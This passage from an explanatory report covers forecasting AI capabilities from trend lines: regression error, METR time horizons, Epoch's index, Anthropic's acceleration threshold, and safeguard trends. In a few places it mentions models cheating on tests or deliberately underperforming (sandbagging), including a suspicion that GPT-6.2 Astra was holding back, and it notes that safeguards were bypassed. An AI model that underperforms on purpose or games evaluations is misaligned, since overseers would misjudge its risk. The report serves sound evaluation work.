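4. Fit a straight line to the logarithms, against either release date or the logarithm of the computing used in training.
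5. Work out how far a new result could fall from the line by chance.

Let *tᵢ* be the release date of model *i* and *yᵢ* the logarithm of its score, with a bar for an average. The line is *y* = *a* + *bt*, and the usual least-squares formulas for it are:

*b* = Σ(*tᵢ* − *t̄*)(*yᵢ* − *ȳ*) / Σ(*tᵢ* − *t̄*)²

*a* = *ȳ* − *b t̄*

The slope *b* is the number of doublings per unit of time, so the doubling time is 1/*b*. The typical scatter of *n* models around the line is:

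*s* = √[Σ(*yᵢ* − *a* − *btᵢ*)² / (*n* − 2)]

For a new model released at time *t\**, the prediction error is larger than *s*:

*s* × √[1 + 1/*n* + (*t\** − *t̄*)² / Σ(*tᵢ* − *t̄*)²]

The extra terms account for uncertainty in the line's height and slope. An error in the slope matters more the further ahead the prediction goes. People often quote a growth rate without a prediction error, which makes it hard to tell whether a new result is surprising.

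A trend line plotted against time reflects everything a developer does to improve its models, while one plotted against computing reflects only that input. Heron 1.5, which took little extra computing, would therefore sit well above the second line. But a developer knows how much computing it plans to use before training starts, so the second line is useful for planning.

### Four models and a fifth

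Suppose a developer released its last four flagship models four months apart, and they could complete tasks that take people 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours, respectively. The base-2 logarithms of these times are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so a line fitted to them rises by one doubling per release and predicts 5, or 32 hours, for the next model. If the prediction error is 0.4 doublings, an ordinary result would fall between about 24 and 42 hours.

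| Result for the fifth model | Distance from 32 hours | Prediction errors |
|---|---|---|
| 90 hours | 1.49 doublings above | 3.7 |
| 40 hours | 0.32 doublings above | 0.8 |
| 12 hours | 1.42 doublings below | 3.5 |

A result of 90 hours suggests a break in the trend, perhaps because of a new training method. It could also mean that the tasks leaked into the training data or that the model cheated, so testers should read its successful attempts. Until they do, the developer should assume that the ability is real.

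A result of 12 hours suggests weak elicitation or deliberate underperformance. The model may also be worse than its predecessor, which can happen if the developer built it to be cheap. Testers can rerun the tasks with better tools and check whether the model also does badly on unrelated tests. Without the other four results, they would have had little reason to doubt the 12-hour result.

Four points justify much less confidence than these multiples suggest. The invented scores lie exactly on a line, so their scatter is zero and the 0.4 must come from other data, such as repeated tests or a longer series. The square root in the formula is also large for so short a series, at 1.58, so a scatter of only 0.25 doublings produces a prediction error of 0.4.

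If the analyst estimated the scatter from four real models, the estimate would be very uncertain. When errors are normally distributed and their size is known, a result at least 3.7 errors from the line in either direction happens about once in 5,000 cases, but when their size is estimated from four points, it happens about once in 15. Such a result would justify rerunning the test, but it would be a poor basis for accusing a model of hiding its abilities.

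### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known scale for such a trend, METR's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model succeeds at 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The human working time indicates how difficult the task is, and the model usually finishes much faster.

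METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt self-contained tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

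Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *k* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* = 16 hours and *k* = 1, the odds of success are 16 to *t*, with *t* in hours. The odds are even for a 16-hour task and 4 to 1, an 80% chance, for a 4-hour task.

Those values are close to the ones for Claude Mythos Preview. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus complains that 50% is a low bar. On the curve, the example model reaches 95% reliability, or odds of 19 to 1, only on tasks of about 50 minutes or less.

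The average also hides a lot of variation between tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. METR found that, among tasks of roughly that length, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In the original data, the best models' horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but growth has been faster recently. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a horizon of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That is 7.5 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.7 months.

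In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, removing some faulty ones and more than doubling the number that take people at least eight hours. It then recalculated the trend:

| Models in the trend | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6 times on both |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 4.6 times, then 6.9 |
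| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10 times, then 17 |

(METR didn't retest the earliest models, so the first row combines their old results with new ones for later models.)

With the new tasks, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The choice of starting date matters even more than the choice of tasks. On the same new tasks, the forecast for next year's horizon could be 3.6 or 17 times this year's, depending on the starting date. Later starting dates also leave fewer models to fit. According to the forum analysis *METR Time Horizons*, METR had only six data points when it first suggested that progress had sped up in 2024.

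METR doesn't test every model either. It says its results aren't a complete record of the most capable models, and its list of recent models without an estimate includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. A trend line through record-setting models is also less reliable because records are partly luck. A model that by chance scores twice as high as it should is more likely to set a record and be included in the trend.

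### Weaknesses of the time horizon

A test can locate a model's limit only if it includes tasks the model fails, and METR was running out of them. Lee reports that the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. At 131 days per doubling, that range spans about 16 months of progress. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. This is a problem for public safety because the tests are least precise for the newest and most capable models.

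METR has since extended the tests to longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially but that models are weaker where a task needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An analyst therefore needs separate evidence before applying the software trend to a danger such as biological weapons, where much of the work is hard to check automatically.

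The human times are also uncertain. As of January, METR had measured them for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are contrived, that the human sample is small and biased, and that the results tell us almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace human workers.

The growth rate in METR's time horizon trend seems robust to uncertainty in human times. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) added this uncertainty to METR's analysis and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less stable. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. He couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, which might also affect the doubling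 time.

Doublings may also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through that easier range in 2023 and 2024. If Fithian is right, their later doublings took more improvement in underlying ability than the same number did in those years.

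### Horizons in real work

Another criticism is that benchmark horizons are far longer than the tasks AI can reliably do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also argues that OpenAI's real-world horizon has grown much more slowly than the benchmark trend predicts.

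His source is OpenAI's own data. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often its coding agents completed research tasks without help. From March to October, estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve through each month's pair of results gives rough horizons:

| Level of success | March 2026 | October 2026 |
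|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours |
| 80% | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is fairly close to METR's trend. The 80% horizon barely grew. These estimates are crude because each curve has only two points and the 80% figures are extrapolated well beyond them. But they suggest that Naam is right about reliability and the absolute length of tasks, and that METR's growth rate is roughly right at the 50% level.

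OpenAI's staff may also have given agents harder work as the models improved, which would make progress look slower than it was. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, notes that OpenAI warns about such changes in the mix of tasks.

The success rate that matters for safety depends on the threat. A hacker who can easily retry may only need a model that works half the time, so the 50% horizon is relevant. Someone who gets only one attempt needs a much more reliable model.

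### Epoch AI's Capabilities Index

One way around saturation is to combine many tests. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, individual benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Its Epoch Capabilities Index joins them into one scale, much as an IQ test combines different kinds of question. The expected score of a model with capability *C* on a benchmark of difficulty *D* is roughly:

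score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

The steepness *α* differs between benchmarks. The fitting procedure estimates every capability, difficulty and steepness together from all the available scores.

This method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 130, a hard one has a difficulty of 150, and both have a steepness of 0.2. An old model scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 130. A new model scores 50% on the hard one, so its capability is 150. A third model, with a capability of 140, connects the benchmarks because it was tested on both, scoring 88% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one. Without its scores, the analyst couldn't know how much harder the second benchmark was.

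Epoch AI scales its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. The index works like a logarithm, so an analyst fits a straight line to the scores without taking logs first. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

The Russian report gives Epoch's estimate of recent progress as 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At 5 points per doubling, 14 points a year is a doubling every 130 days, almost exactly METR's figure of 131 days. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the conversion rate came from comparing the two scales.

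The index has its own faults:

- Scores for old models can shift when Epoch adds new data, even if nobody has retested them.
- A developer can train for popular benchmarks, or publish only its best results. Epoch reduces the second problem by running tests itself and using independent leaderboards.
- A specialised model can get a low score overall and still be very good in its field. A model that was dangerous only in biology could look unremarkable.

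Epoch publishes a separate index for cybersecurity, which is closer to what a risk assessor needs. But points on either index don't measure risk.

### A threshold that needs a series

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for automated AI research that an assessor can't apply to one model by itself. Under Anthropic's definition, a company crosses the threshold if its models could fully replace its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically.

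The second condition is that Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall capabilities at twice the normal rate, and that automation is plausibly a substantial cause of the doubling. Anthropic compares the rate with what it would otherwise expect and with the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much to the research, measured over at least three model generations.

Doubling the rate means squaring the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, a company uses three times as much computing in a year and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Two such years produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so a company that makes that gain in one year has doubled its rate. An 18-fold gain, though twice the usual ninefold gain, would be only 1.3 times the normal rate.

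It is also different from doubling researchers' productivity, as Anthropic clarified in April 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the best internal model thought AI made them about 12 times as productive, while the company's measured progress had roughly doubled.

Anthropic measures this progress with its own version of the Epoch index and reports the trend in its 2026 system cards. In the spring it fitted a line to eight of its frontier models, ending with Opus 4.6, and got a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, or about five months ahead of the trend. The next release, Opus 4.7, was 1 point above the line, within the normal scatter. A reader could reasonably have treated Mythos Preview as a single jump then.

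By autumn that view was harder to defend. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports the result of eleven weeks' work with the company's internal data. These are the main estimates of how much faster Anthropic's progress had become:

| Basis of the estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public Risk Report, August | Less than 2 |
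| METR's calculation from the private version | 1.97 |
| METR's main estimate for Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across METR's alternative methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's estimate with all developers' models included | 1.4 |

Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) includes the calculation from the private report. In that report, Anthropic had written that it was plausible the true figure exceeded 2, but the public didn't learn this in August. The last two rows come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its rivals may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

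The choice of models also mattered here. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still see one jump at Mythos followed by ordinary progress. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) Adding recent internal models ruled out that interpretation and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. So a trend that leaves out unreleased models can miss an acceleration when outsiders would most want to know about it.

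The data alone couldn't settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, because the limit was exactly 2 and the interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the later evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed it. Anthropic acknowledged in November that it had met the threshold, though on the basis of expected progress. It would have avoided much of this dispute if it had said beforehand whether it would act when its best estimate reached 2 or as soon as it could no longer rule out 2.

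Measuring the trend doesn't establish its cause, either. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the current acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

Outsiders can't do much to resolve this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that publishing the causes could help other companies go faster and make the risks worse. That reason is serious, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that almost nobody outside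 the two organisations can judge how convincing the data are.

### Predicting when a model will reach a limit

The European Commission's Code of Practice also requires signatories to estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, and to explain their assumptions and uncertainties. They can make this estimate only from results across a series of models.

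The basic calculation is short. If a model's score is *x*, the next tier begins at *L* and the doubling time is *D*, the expected wait is:

*D* × log₂(*L*/*x*)

Suppose Aldermoor's best model has a horizon of 16 hours and the next tier begins at 64 hours, two doublings away. At METR's doubling times of 165, 131 and 89 days, Aldermoor would reach that tier in about 11, 9 and 6 months, respectively. Allowing for a prediction error of 0.4 doublings widens the range to roughly 5 to 13 months. Even a range this wide can help Aldermoor plan. If a stronger filter takes six months to build, Aldermoor should start now, whereas a test of the current model would show only that it hasn't reached the tier yet.

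The best reason to measure trends is that they give developers time to prepare. A developer that relies on tests done just before release may find that its model is dangerous and have no suitable safeguards ready. Aldermoor has a better chance of avoiding that if it also tracks early signs, such as partial success on the hardest tasks. In a May review of Anthropic's previous Risk Report, METR (2026) recommended that the company report more leading indicators of AI progress.

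Predicting models' capabilities from the computing power used to train them has proved difficult, as Anthropic admitted in October 2024 about the sixfold safety margin in its first policy. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

A small error in the slope can change whether a larger model is predicted to cross a limit. Suppose a model is 12 points below the limit, and the analyst knows only that each doubling of computing adds between 3 and 7 points. A model with six times the computing, or about 2.6 doublings, would gain between 8 and 18 points, so it could end up anywhere from 4 points below the limit to 6 points above it.

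Anthropic considered the danger minimal at the time because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need quantitative predictions later. It was right to admit this, and past smooth progress was only modest reassurance. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past results and checked how well each one predicted data it hadn't been fitted to. Three of the four measures of progress showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models. A developer that extended the older, slower trend would have expected too little from those models and prepared too late.

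Trends can also slow. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing and can no longer grow so quickly. METR's findings at Anthropic show little sign of a slowdown so far.

### Safeguards don't follow the capability line

Capabilities have improved fairly steadily because developers keep adding computing power, data and better methods. Safeguards depend much more on each developer's decisions. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute found that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. It also found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. But while its experts needed about ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, they needed more than seven hours for a model released six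 months later. A general trend in capability would not have predicted that improvement.

Safeguards can also get worse while capabilities improve. GPT-6.2 Astra's weaker resistance to jailbreaks in early tests is a recent example.

The improving trend across the three Mythos results in Anthropic's sandbox tests (39%, 21% and 3.1%) is almost useless for forecasting the next model's result. A line fitted to the logarithms of these results predicts about 1%, but with only three points, the 95% range for that prediction extends from practically zero to beyond 100%.

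### On trend and over the limit

A model can match its forecast exactly and still be unacceptable. Suppose the fifth model in the earlier example gets the predicted 32 hours, but the developer's limit for release without stronger safeguards is 24 hours. A report that called this result "in line with expectations" would be accurate but could encourage a bad decision. Conversely, a model far above its trend may pose little danger if its result is still well below the limit.

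The best argument against making release decisions from trends is that a trend describes what developers have been doing, and they may have been heading steadily towards something dangerous. People also get used to regular growth. If every model doubles the last one's time horizon, the step from 16 to 32 hours looks the same as the step from 2 to 4, even if only the later step crosses the safety limit.

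But the developer would also make a mistake if it used the limit alone and the model scored 12 hours. It would record a comfortable pass, at half the limit, for a model that should be well over it, judging by the developer's earlier models. A long series of biology scores would likewise have helped to show whether GPT-6.2 Astra's modest progress in OpenAI's tests was normal for a new flagship model, though it couldn't have shown whether the model was holding back, as Mowshowitz suspected.
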